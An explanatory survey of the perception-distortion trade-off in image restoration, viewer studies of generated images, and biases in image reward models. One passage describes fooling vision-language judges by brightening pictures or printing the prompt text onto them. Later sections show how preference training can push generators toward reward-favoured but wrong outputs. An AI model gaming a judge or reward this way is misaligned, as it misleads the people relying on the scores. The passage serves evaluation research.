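This argument alone does not establish a conflict, because a curve that never rises could still be flat. If Y determined X exactly, a program could return X and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly realistic. A conflict requires that several originals could have produced the same input, and that the most accurate method is unrealistic. Blau and Michaeli show separately that this is usually the case. When the input is ambiguous in this way and a distortion measure has a single best method, that method cannot match the distribution of real images and keep matching it under every small change to the problem. If several methods tie for best, at least one of them is unrealistic.

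Their illustration uses noisy pictures of handwritten digits, from a collection that also contains some blank images. A program that minimises squared error averages all the digits that might be under the noise, which gives a blur. Minimising the chance of returning the wrong image avoids the blur, because the program picks the single most probable image. But each digit image has a prior probability of 1 in 59,400, while the blank has 1 in 11, so the program returns more and more blanks as the noise gets heavier.

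### The price in squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for one pair of measures. Distortion is squared error, and realism is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The lowest error at distance P is

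D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the error of the posterior mean, which is the average of all originals that could have produced the input, each weighted by its probability. P* is the distance between the distribution of those averages and the distribution of real images.

The formula follows from a property of squared error. Because the program knows nothing about X beyond what Y reveals, its error splits into two parts:

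E[‖X − X̂‖²] = D* + E[‖X* − X̂‖²]

where X* is the posterior mean. No method can avoid the first part. The second is the cost of moving away from the average. The averages start at distance P* from real images, so bringing them to distance P means moving them by at least P* − P, and the cost is the square of that. Freirich and colleagues show that a weighted blend of the posterior mean and the most accurate perfectly realistic restoration achieves exactly this minimum. Recent work on restoration, such as Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026), still takes this curve as its standard.

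### A single pixel

Suppose a picture has one pixel, whose true value is +1 or −1, and the blurred input leaves both equally likely. The posterior mean is 0, which is always off by 1, for a squared error of 1, and looks like no real pixel. A program that draws +1 or −1 at random produces perfectly realistic pixels, but it is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of 2. Drawing +0.5 or −0.5 at random gives squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25, and the output is at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest real pixel value. The formula gives the same average, since D* and P* are both 1 and 1 + (1 − 0.5)² = 1.25.

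Each step towards realism adds more error than the one before. Reducing the distance from 1 to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the error, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.19. Slightly sharpening a blurred restoration therefore reduces accuracy very little.

The best compromise depends on how one measures realism. An ideal observer would recognise every +0.5 as fake, because real pixels never have that value. To fool that observer more often, a program should return 0 half the time and draw +1 or −1 otherwise. This raises the error to 1.5, but the observer is now right only 75% of the time. Neither distance directly measures what people find natural. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) notes that estimates of an image's probability also respond to its background and low-level complexity, and so can diverge from how plausible the image looks.

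The doubling of the error from 1 to 2 is the worst case. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, a loss of about 3 decibels. When a degradation removes little information, the minimum error is small, so perfect realism adds little error.

The added error is often well below the limit. Suppose the true value and the independent noise added to it are both normally distributed with variance 1. The posterior mean is half the noisy value and has the minimum error, 0.5, but its outputs vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. Multiplying the noisy value by 0.71 gives the outputs the correct spread and raises the error to 0.586, 17% above the minimum.

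This solution makes the outputs realistic as a collection, which is all that the formula for D(P) requires. A stricter condition is that the outputs for each input follow the distribution of originals that could have produced that input. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this condition for normal distributions, where perfect realism exactly doubles the lowest achievable error. In the example with noise, the error would be 1.0 instead of 0.586.

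### When viewers like more contrast than real images have

Blau and Michaeli's theorem and the formula for D(P) concern realism, not preference. None of these papers draws the following inference from the formula. Suppose viewers like exaggerated contrast, and preference training leads the program to draw +1.3 or −1.3. The squared errors are now 0.09 and 5.29, which average 2.69. The outputs have also moved away from real pixels, to a distance of 0.3.

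| Output | Average squared error | Distance from real pixels | Lowest possible error at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| +1 or −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| +1.3 or −1.3 | 2.69 | 0.3 | 1.49 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Going from 0 to ±1 trades accuracy for realism, as the theorem requires, but going from ±1 to ±1.3 makes both worse. A program that drew +0.7 or −0.7 would have the same distance of 0.3 with an error of only 1.49. The theorem allows results like ±1.3 but does not require or explain them. When preference training overshoots what is natural, the explanation has to come from the training objective, as in the saturation example.

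A generator that has learned the distribution of real images well already produces values close to ±1. Even a small push towards extra contrast makes it overshoot those values, which adds error without making the images more realistic.

The last row of the table shows the result if viewers prefer bright pixels to dark ones and training makes the program always return +1. No single output looks wrong, because +1 is a real value, but the outputs as a whole are further from real pixels than the grey guess of 0 was, because dark pixels have disappeared. A viewer who sees one picture at a time cannot notice this loss of statistical realism.

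### Usefulness for recognition

A person restoring a photograph of a car may care only about reading its number plate. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, add such tasks to the theory. They measure usefulness by how often a classifier assigns the restored image to the wrong one of two classes. The function of interest is the lowest error rate that any restoration method can reach with distortion of at most D and a distance from real images of at most P:

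C(D, P) = min error rate subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

For a fixed classifier, they prove that C never rises when either limit is loosened, and that it is convex if d is. The proof has the same structure as Blau and Michaeli's and, like theirs, does not rule out a flat curve. It shows that requiring more accuracy or realism can never help recognition and may hurt it, but not by how much in a given case.

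Processing a degraded image cannot add information about the original, so the best possible classifier cannot have a lower error rate on restored images than on the degraded ones.

Suppose a blurred character on a license plate is a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3. A reader who knows these odds and always answers "3" is wrong 30% of the time. A realistic restorer draws a sharp 3 in 70% of cases and a sharp 8 in the rest. Someone who reads the restored character is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42% of the time. Restoration makes the character easier to read but the answer less reliable, and it removes the blur that showed the character was uncertain.

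Restoration can still help people and existing software, which are not optimal classifiers and may handle blur badly. If the degradation is known, Liu, Zhang and Xiong recommend skipping restoration and training a classifier on simulated degraded images. If it is unknown, they recommend training the restorer to reduce a fixed classifier's error rate directly.

### Hallucinated detail

Restoration researchers use the term hallucination for what *HalluGen* (2025) defines as visually plausible yet incorrect content. The paper reports that even experts disagree considerably when they label it. Squared error is a poor measure of hallucination. If a pixel is either +1 or −1, always guessing 0 makes the uncertainty visible, whereas picking one of the two values at random hides it and is wrong half the time.

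Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, approach the problem through information theory. They measure how unpredictable the restoration error is, using a quantity called entropy power. For a picture with d pixel values, the uncertainty that the degradation itself leaves is

N(X|Y) = (1 / 2πe) · exp(2h(X|Y) / d)

where h is the entropy of the original given the input. For normally distributed values, entropy power measures variance. Cohen and colleagues prove that a perfectly realistic restoration has an error with at least twice this uncertainty. They use the stricter kind of realism, which applies to each input separately, so the output and the original behave like two independent draws from the same distribution. The error is the difference between the draws, and its entropy power is at least the sum of theirs.

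Short of perfect realism, the minimum uncertainty is at least N(X|Y) multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is more severe for larger images. With their distance from perfect realism set at 1, the factor is about 1.04 for one pixel value, 1.75 for a hundred and 1.97 for ten thousand. But the factor depends only on the distance divided by the number of values, and a fixed total distance allows less distance per value in a larger image. The apparent effect of size therefore comes largely from fixing the total distance instead of the distance per value.

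Entropy power is also an imperfect proxy for hallucination. It is zero for a pixel that can only be +1 or −1, so the bound gives no guarantee there, even though outputting the wrong sign is clearly a hallucination. The bound works better for continuous variation in shade and texture than for whether an object is present.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) deals with false details more directly. It considers the feasible set of an input, which is every realistic image that could have produced that input within the allowed noise. In this framework, a program hallucinates when it returns the original image x plus a detail that x does not have. This can happen only if the detail leaves almost no trace in the input.

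If a program's outputs are realistic and fit the input, no false detail can be larger than the greatest difference between two images in the same feasible set, taken over all inputs. For the single pixel, the set is {−1, +1} and the limit is 2. Developers can estimate the limit without knowing the original. But the estimate depends on the images used to represent what is realistic, so a sample of medical scans without a rare abnormality could make the estimate too low.

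Some hallucination is unavoidable under fairly ordinary conditions. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a program will add small false details if noise in the input barely changes its output, or if its restorations fit the input and are all very similar. These details are small relative to the range of images that fit the input, so they could be large enough to matter when the image is badly degraded. A program can avoid the second condition by returning several clearly different restorations, but most users want one picture.

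Whether a false detail matters depends on how the image is used. Iagaru and colleagues note that a false detail may be unacceptable for measurement but still leave the image useful for diagnosis. They add that such details are often too small to noticeably affect root-mean-square error and similar scores.

### Pictures without an original

A text-to-image generator usually has no original image to recover. Millions of different pictures would be correct for "a cat on a sofa", so distortion from any one of them is not a sensible measure of accuracy. The theorem would hold if the prompt were treated as a severely degraded version of a particular photograph, but the output with the lowest squared error would then be a blurred average of all pictures of cats on sofas, which is not what users want.

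For general facts, statistical realism and accuracy mostly go together. Nearly all real hands have five fingers, so a generator that matches real images more closely will produce fewer hands with six. The perception-distortion trade-off therefore does not explain malformed hands. Greater realism also need not make images less faithful to the prompt, since a generator could in principle choose at random from the real images that fit it.

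Realism and accuracy conflict again when the prompt refers to something specific. Suppose a user asks for a particular bridge, and the generator has not learned enough to tell whether it has five arches or seven. If both are equally likely, a crisp image with either number looks realistic but is wrong half the time, just like drawing +1 or −1 for the pixel. The results on restoration apply more directly when a user supplies a picture to enlarge, repair or animate, because some of the output can then be checked against a real scene.

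Preference training can turn this uncertainty into a consistent error. Suppose the bridge has five arches, and the generator draws five in half its pictures and seven in the other half. Judges who have never seen the bridge prefer the grander seven-arch version by 60 to 40. If a reward model learns that preference and training reaches the optimum at β = 0.1, the seven-arch version becomes about 58 times as common as the five-arch one, and the share of wrong pictures rises from half to about 98%. If the bridge really had seven arches, the same training would make about 98% of the pictures right.

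## Experiments with viewers: first impressions and close inspection

Vision researchers found in the 1990s that people tend to like photographs with slightly stronger colour than the original, even when they can tell that the result looks a little unnatural. More recent experiments with generated images measure how attractive viewers find the images and how often they notice that something is wrong.

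### Colour and contrast

The early experiments varied chroma, the strength of a colour as distinct from its lightness and hue. A ripe tomato has more chroma than a faded brick. In *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* (1993), Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder changed the chroma of digitised photographs and had viewers score them for quality, naturalness and colourfulness. Viewers generally preferred a picture more colourful than the original.

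In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) compared the effects of changing chroma and hue in images. They multiplied either the chroma or the hue angle of every pixel by a constant, kept lightness the same, and had ten people rate the results. Moving the hues away from the original made the pictures look worse and less natural. Changing the chroma had less effect. Ratings of quality and naturalness still mostly moved together, but they differed slightly and consistently because people preferred more colourful, somewhat unnatural pictures.

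De Ridder (1996), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, varied saturation at several levels of lightness and found that both ratings always rose and then fell as saturation increased. The gap between them was most noticeable at the original lightness and smallest in the darkest pictures. The rise and fall supports the shape of the liking curve in the earlier saturation example, but not its numbers.

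In 2009, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, in *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, tested how far apart the preferred and most natural settings are. Twenty people, nine of them employees of Philips Research, scored two scenes at six levels of chroma. They saw each version flat and at four strengths of stereoscopic depth, and scored quality and naturalness in separate sessions. The researchers described each colour by its lightness and two colour coordinates, a and b, which give

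chroma = √(a² + b²)

Multiplying both coordinates by 1.2 raises the chroma by 20% without changing hue or lightness. The original pictures scored highest for naturalness, while the versions with 20% more chroma scored highest for quality. Both scores were lower for the two duller versions and for the most colourful one, which had 80% more chroma than the original.

In the stereoscopic pictures, chroma level explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the difference between quality and naturalness scores. In the flat pictures, which are more like a generator's output, chroma had no statistically significant effect on that difference. The evidence for ordinary pictures therefore comes mainly from the older experiments, at least one of which had only ten viewers.

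According to Kuijsters and colleagues, earlier experiments with black-and-white photographs gave a similar result for brightness contrast: viewers preferred more contrast than the original had, although they realised it looked somewhat unnatural. The researchers attribute these preferences to extra chroma or contrast making things easier to tell apart. If two colours are equally light, multiplying their chroma by 1.2 moves them 20% further apart in the colour space, so the boundary between them stands out more. Changing the hues has no such general effect, which could explain why viewers didn't prefer altered hues. This explanation is plausible, but Kuijsters and colleagues did not test whether viewers could find or recognise objects better in the more colourful pictures.

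The best setting also depends on the scene. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko varied the colours of several scenes and found that for some scenes viewers gave the highest ratings to versions close to the original, while for others they preferred clearly altered versions. A generator that learned only the average preference would add colour to both kinds of scene.

Viewers also can't reliably tell whether colours are accurate. *Color reproduction and the naturalness constraint* (1999) defines the naturalness of an object's colour as its similarity to the typical colour of such objects. Viewers judged skin, grass and sky more consistently than they judged a shirt, presumably because a shirt can be almost any colour. If a program turns a blue shirt green while restoring a photograph, the picture can look perfectly natural even though the shirt is the wrong colour.

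The colour experiments suggest that judges in preference training will slightly favour the more colourful of two similar pictures, as long as neither is much more colourful than people like. Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training, as the saturation example showed. But the colour experiments varied colour and contrast, not sharpness or fine texture, so they don't show whether people overvalue detail in the same way.

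### Single pictures and whole collections

Someone who picks the more vivid of two pictures may not want every picture to be vivid. Shops set their televisions to bright, saturated colours so that they stand out on a wall of screens, but a buyer may find the same setting tiring at home. One hypothesis is that preference training has a similar problem, because judges compare individual pictures while developers are choosing between generators whose pictures people will see in large numbers.

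Some made-up numbers show how the two kinds of judgement can disagree. Suppose people prefer a vivid picture to a muted one 60:40, which gives the vivid one a score advantage of 0.405. Suppose they also dislike sameness, so that the value of a collection in which a share q of the pictures is vivid is

0.405q − 0.4q²

Pairwise comparisons measure the first term, while the second matters only when someone looks at the collection. When half of the pictures are vivid, the collection has a value of about 0.10, close to the maximum. Preference training at β = 0.1 would make about 98% of them vivid, as in the earlier examples, lowering the value to about 0.01. The reward model's scores would still improve, because it scores each picture separately.

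The colour experiments support only the first half of the hypothesis, that people tend to prefer stronger colour in individual pictures. To test the second half, researchers could show people a page of pictures made before a generator's preference training and a page made after it, and ask which they prefer. They could also have people use each version of the generator for several weeks. If people chose the tuned generator's pages as often as its individual pictures, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for collections of that size.

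There is some evidence that seeing generated pictures changes later judgements. In 2026, the science magazine Nautilus described a preprint by the sociologist AJ Alvero and colleagues, in which 570 mock recruiters assessed job applicants whose profiles had either real or AI-generated photographs. After seeing a profile with an AI-generated face, recruiters rated candidates with real photographs 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, and were less likely to invite these candidates to an interview.

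So how people value a picture can depend on which others they have seen. But the recruiters judged the real faces more harshly, whereas under the hypothesis people would tire of the polished ones. If generated pictures raise people's standards instead, later judges might demand even more polish, and new preference data would push generators further that way. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and it tested judgements of job applicants, not of picture quality.

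### Faces and smiles

Nautilus also reports an experiment that the plastic surgeon Nitzan Kenig and colleagues published in April 2026. Three plastic surgeons rated the attractiveness of women's faces on a ten-point scale. They gave 50 AI-generated faces an average of 7.8 and 50 photographs of real models an average of 6.9. Nobody had asked the generators for attractive faces, and one prompt, "young ugly female face", produced a picture that looked like a fashion model. That picture has high perceived quality and poor prompt faithfulness.

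The ratings of 100 faces give a fairly precise picture of these surgeons' tastes, but with only three judges, they are much weaker evidence of anyone else's. If people in general were evenly divided over which set was more attractive, three randomly chosen judges would all favour the AI-generated set one time in eight. The judges' shared profession may also have shaped their idea of a good face. They didn't know that the set contained AI-generated images, but told the researchers they suspected it, so their opinion of such images may have influenced the scores. The two sets also showed different faces, so differences in lighting, make-up or pose could account for some of the gap.

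The experiment can't show why the generated faces were attractive. Alvero told Nautilus that generators learn from online images, in which attractive people are overrepresented, and that human feedback during training may have pushed faces further towards common ideals. The neuroscientist Alice Mado Proverbio suggested that generators combine the most common features of many faces, so the results look average and therefore familiar, which people tend to find attractive. The overrepresentation and the averaging would make faces more attractive even without preference training.

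Viewers can like a generated face without believing that it is real. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, participants found AI-generated faces more attractive than real ones but could still tell the two apart at better than chance. Participants in a study by Proverbio and colleagues, which Nautilus also describes, did worse. They recognised only 33% of AI-generated faces as fake and 62% of real faces as real, which would be slightly worse than guessing if they saw equal numbers of each.

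Expert viewers might be expected to prefer what is realistic in their own field. *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* compares the ratings of dentists, dental students and laypeople. They rated the attractiveness of smiles after real orthodontic treatment and of AI-generated smiles:

| Viewers | Real treatment result | AI-generated smile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
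| Dentists | 42.6 | 76.6 | 34.0 |
| Dental students | 32.4 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| Laypeople | 37.8 | 81.1 | 43.3 |

Dentists had the smallest preference for the AI-generated smiles, but it was still large. The scores were for attractiveness, so they don't show whether the dentists missed errors. A dentist can find a smile attractive and also know that no treatment would produce it in a particular patient.

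That distinction matters if someone uses such a picture to plan treatment or to show a patient what to expect. *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance* likewise reports that viewers found AI-generated orthodontic results more attractive than real ones, and that all groups of participants struggled to tell the two apart. It also notes that real treatment is limited by the patient's anatomy, bones and gums, while a generated picture is not. A more attractive picture could therefore be less useful for planning, and viewers might not be able to tell by looking at it.

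### What viewers notice with more time

How long people look at a picture affects what they notice. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, using a public website where visitors judged whether pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated. The main phase ran from February to June 2024 and collected 539,749 judgements from 37,568 participants. The pictures were 149 photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

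After a participant had judged five pictures, the website showed each later picture for a randomly chosen time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no time limit. The table gives the results for the AI-generated pictures. The last column shows the share that fewer than half of viewers recognised as AI-generated.

| Viewing time | Correct judgements | Pictures that fooled most viewers |
|---|---|---|
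| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| No limit | about 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, and then levelled off. If viewers had caught more AI-generated pictures only by becoming more suspicious of everything, they would also have called more of the real photographs fake. They apparently used the extra time to find actual differences between the two kinds of picture.

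Accuracy changed much more for some pictures than it did on average. Viewers recognised that one picture was AI-generated 27% of the time after one second and 70% after 20 seconds. For another, accuracy rose from 44% to 82%.

#### Which errors take time to see

Kamali and colleagues sorted the visible signs of AI generation into five types:

- Anatomical errors include extra fingers, merged bodies and an overlong neck.
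- Stylistic artifacts include waxy or glossy skin, very soft hair and a cinematic look.
- Functional errors are objects that couldn't work or that someone is using in an implausible way, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Garbled text also belongs here.
- Violations of physics include shadows that point in different directions and reflections that don't match the scene.
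- Sociocultural errors are scenes that are very unlikely in the culture or period shown, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

To compare the types of flaw, the researchers annotated the 218 AI-generated pictures that participants had identified less than 80% of the time. After one second, viewers correctly identified 60% of the pictures with stylistic artifacts, 59% of those with anatomical errors and 55% of those with functional errors. Unlimited time improved accuracy by 18% for functional errors and by 11% for each of the other two. Functional errors are often away from the main subject, and viewers may need to know how the object works to notice them.

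Viewers' comments suggest that they pay particular attention to bodies. Anatomical errors appeared in 51.4% of the annotated pictures and were mentioned in 61% of comments, while functional errors appeared in 58.7% of the pictures but were mentioned in only 21% of comments. The comparison is rough because the comments were not limited to the 218 annotated pictures, and because a language model, GPT-3.5, sorted the comments by theme.

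Preference training can encourage some of the stylistic artifacts, such as smooth skin. Here they helped people recognise a picture as artificial. Kamali and colleagues asked only whether each picture was real, so their results don't show whether people disliked these features. A viewer may correctly call a portrait fake because the skin is too smooth and still prefer it to one with visible pores.

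#### How viewing time could change the training signal

A made-up example shows why this matters for preference data. One picture of a guitarist has attractive lighting but slack strings. Another is plainer and has no errors. Suppose that judges who don't notice the strings choose the attractive picture 80% of the time, while judges who do notice always reject it. If 30% notice, the attractive picture wins

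0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. If judges look longer and 60% notice, it wins only 32%, and the reward model learns the opposite. The result changes direction once 37.5% of judges notice the error.

The same generator, trained on the same pictures, could therefore keep producing slack strings or learn to avoid them, depending on how long the judges looked. This assumes that the reward model's input resolution is high enough to show the strings, which it may not be, and that judges care about the error once they notice it. Some preference datasets were built with instructions to put appearance ahead of correctness, and a judge following them could notice the slack strings and still choose the attractive picture.

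People who judge which picture they prefer may also notice fewer errors than Kamali and colleagues' participants did in the same amount of time. Those participants knew that some pictures were fake and were trying to find them. Someone choosing the better picture has less reason to check the strings of a guitar. But seeing two pictures side by side could make an error more obvious. An experiment could settle this by recording which picture people preferred and which errors they noticed at each viewing time.

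#### How far the percentages apply

The researchers started with more than 3,000 generated pictures and kept those that did not immediately look artificial. They also left out of the analysis any picture that more than 90% of viewers had identified correctly. Both choices make detection look harder than it would be for ordinary output.

In a second phase, the researchers tested how selecting the pictures themselves had affected the results. They used the prompts for 39 of the chosen pictures to generate 482 new ones, without selecting among them. The chosen pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. People who publish generated pictures also tend to pick the best of several attempts, so pictures in circulation may contain fewer visible errors than a generator's usual output.

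Accuracy also varied with the kind of picture. Participants were right about 72.7% of AI-generated portraits and 77.2% of full-body pictures. Portraits often have simple poses and blurred backgrounds, which leave fewer places for errors to appear. A generator that learned to produce more close portraits could therefore become harder to detect without getting better at drawing hands or objects. But accuracy did not consistently rise with complexity. Participants were right about only 73.4% of candid group scenes, which Kamali and colleagues consider the most complex kind.

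The generators also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may make fewer errors of each type, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The finding that people take longer to notice a badly constructed object than an odd texture is more likely to hold for newer generators, because it depends partly on how people look at pictures.

### Food that looks slightly wrong

A small error can reveal that a picture is artificial and also make it unpleasant to look at. The uncanny valley is the idea that something almost lifelike can be more unsettling than something obviously artificial. Researchers usually apply the idea to robots and faces, but a 2025 study in the journal *Appetite* tested it with food.

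According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Food Images Can Make People Feel Uncomfortable* (2025), 95 participants rated 38 images for eeriness, warmth and realism, and completed a questionnaire on how reluctant they were to try unfamiliar foods. The images showed realistic food, slightly imperfect AI-generated food, obviously unrealistic AI-generated food and rotten food. Participants found the slightly imperfect food the most unsettling, and found both the real food and the obviously unrealistic food more pleasant.

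In a KSL article on customers' dislike of AI-generated menus, the psychologist Alexander Diel says people are very sensitive to anything slightly wrong with food because it can make them ill. If so, an error that hardly matters in a landscape could ruin a picture of a meal. A single reward model for all subjects would have to learn this difference.

*Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images*, by Califano and Spence, compared real and AI-generated pictures of foods that ranged from unprocessed to highly processed. When participants did not know how a picture was made, they rated the AI-generated version as significantly more appetising, according to the University of Oxford (2024). When they did know, they tended to rate the two versions about equally.

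In a separate part of that research, participants who were asked to identify the AI-generated pictures found it very easy. So people may enjoy pictures that they could recognise as artificial if asked to check. The same pictures can produce different results depending on what viewers are told and what they are asked to do.

In *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content*, Diel, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) used more carefully matched pictures, pairing 60 real food photographs with AI-generated pictures of the same foods. They had 87 people rate the pictures on 100-point scales. They criticise earlier work on eerie AI-generated food for not pairing real and generated pictures properly. Without such pairs, a difference in ratings could come from the food itself.

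With matched pairs, participants rated the AI-generated food about 11 points lower for realism and about 3 points lower for how much they wanted to eat it. Ratings of healthiness and calorie content did not differ significantly. Participants could apparently still recognize the food and judge it accordingly, even when the picture looked less real.

In 14 of the 60 pairs, however, participants found the AI-generated picture more realistic than the photograph, and in 11 of those they also wanted to eat the generated food more. In 40 of the other 46 pairs, they wanted to eat the generated food less. Realism and appeal usually went together, but Diel and colleagues did not vary realism independently. Either may have influenced the other, or something else, such as better lighting, could have improved both ratings.

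The food experiments conflict partly because they used different pictures. The label "AI-generated" covers both a picture of a well-lit burger without obvious errors and one of a burger with rubbery lettuce. Preference training could make the first kind more common if judges notice the lettuce and reject it, but it could also make the lighting more attractive without fixing the lettuce.

### Separating preference training from other causes

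None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference training. The colour experiments come closest to isolating a single feature, because the researchers changed only chroma or hue, but they used ordinary photographs rather than generated pictures. The experiments on faces, smiles and food compare generated pictures with real ones, and the two can differ in subject, lighting, composition and many other ways.

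Comparing generators doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either. Kamali and colleagues noticed that Midjourney often produced stylistic artifacts that were hard to remove, while Firefly tended to make people look unnaturally cheerful. These generators also differ in training data, design and default settings, so preference training is only one possible explanation for these differences.

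To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to compare one generator before and after that training, with the same prompts, starting noise and guidance. Xu and colleagues came much closer to this when they compared Stable Diffusion with a tuned version, but they measured only which pictures people preferred. A fuller experiment would also vary the viewing time and ask separately which picture people liked, which looked more natural and where they saw errors. If the tuned generator's advantage shrank as people looked longer, this would be direct evidence that training had improved first impressions more than the parts of a picture that need a closer look.

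## Tests of what the scoring models reward

A reward model is easier to test than a viewer, because it always gives the same picture the same score. An auditor takes a picture x with its prompt c, changes one property to get a second picture x′, and calculates the change in score:

Δ = r(x′, c) − r(x, c)

If x′ is simply brighter and Δ is positive across many pictures, the model rewards brightness. Testing several strengths of the change shows whether the score keeps rising or starts to fall, which determined whether training did harm in the saturation example. The auditor also needs to know which picture people prefer, since higher scores for slightly stronger colour may just match viewers' preferences.

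The raw size of Δ means little because each scorer has its own scale. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) scored pictures of everyday scenes made by Google's generator Nano Banana. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.98 for HPSv3, 0.68 for ImageReward and 0.036 for HPSv2. An increase of 0.1 would therefore be about 0.03 standard deviations for HPSv3 but 2.8 for HPSv2.

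### Blur, brightness and colour

Guo and colleagues argue in a position paper that tuning generators to one general standard of beauty makes them ignore users who want something else. In one test, they compared clean versions of 2,928 real photographs with the originals, which had deliberate effects such as blur. HPSv3 scored the clean versions 5.9 points higher on average, or about two of the standard deviations given above. The gap was 13.2 points for analogue degradation and about 8 for blur and exposure effects.

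These effects are very large. For two pictures 5.9 points apart, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the clean one wins more than 99% of comparisons. HPSv3's actual prediction is less extreme because the model also estimates its uncertainty. A penalty for blur makes sense when the blur is accidental, but the same penalty applies when a photographer blurs a picture on purpose. The gap isolates the effect only if the clean version otherwise matches the photograph.

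General-purpose vision-language models, which researchers increasingly use as judges, may have similar weaknesses. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) describes ways to raise such a judge's score without making a picture match its prompt any better. Some are photo edits, such as increasing the brightness or applying gamma correction, which mainly lightens or darkens the midtones. A cruder method prints the whole prompt on the picture, so a judge checking for "a red dog" finds those words even if there is no red dog.

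Generators tuned with different scorers show that not every popular scorer pushes them towards brighter, more saturated pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. It used reward models to choose the better and worse of several attempts, and trained generators on the resulting pairs. A follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), reports that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, complex composition and vivid colours, while PickScore shows the opposite tendency.

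Whether such a bias helps a generator depends on how its pictures already look. PickScore worked better for BrushNet, which already produces vibrant pictures, while HPSv2 worked better for FLUX.1 Fill, which produces plain ones. This fits the saturation example, in which extra colour helps only up to a point.

The earlier study also found that the generator trained with HPSv2 beat most of its competitors when other public reward models judged the results. When GPT-4 judged them, the version of BrushNet trained with PickScore was largely better. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 and many other scorers share biases. If so, tuning a generator against one scorer and checking it with another is a much weaker test than it appears.

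None of these studies raises the saturation of otherwise identical pictures in small steps and reports the preference scores at each step. That experiment would need few resources, since researchers could reuse the design of the 2009 chroma study. If HPSv2's score peaked at about 20% extra chroma, as those viewers' quality ratings did, its scoring of vivid colour would match theirs. If the score were still rising at 80%, training a generator to raise it would probably produce oversaturated pictures.

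### Faces with one expression changed

Guo and colleagues came close to testing a single property, facial expression. They had Nano Banana generate a happy face and then edit it to look sad, angry or fearful, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. Each reward model then scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion. A model was correct if it scored the edited face higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

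| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored a happy face above an angry one 81% of the time. In one example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, the happy face scored 14.6 and the angry one 11.4. If a generator made both faces equally often before tuning, tuning it on these scores with β = 1 would make the happy face about 25 times as common as the angry one.

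ImageReward is a BLIP network with further training on human choices, and it did much worse than BLIP on all three emotions. This suggests that the preference training caused the errors, rather than an inability to recognise anger. HPSv2 did considerably better than ImageReward, so preference datasets may not all have the same effect.

Generators showed a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues asked several of them for emotional faces and used BLIP to score how well each picture showed the emotion. For anger, DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux tuned with DanceGRPO, scored 0.27, while Flux Dev, which they treat as its base, scored 0.51. For happiness, DanceFlux scored higher, with 0.61 compared with 0.50 for Flux Dev.

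### Asking for an ugly picture

The main experiment tested whether generators would make conventionally bad pictures when asked. Guo and colleagues took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly drew two to four traits from a list of 12, such as lighting, colour and detail. They took descriptions of a bad result for each trait from the rating guidelines of VisionReward, a reward model that scores such traits separately. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, then rewrote the caption to ask for those bad results, for example a noisy picture with poor lighting and hardly any background detail.

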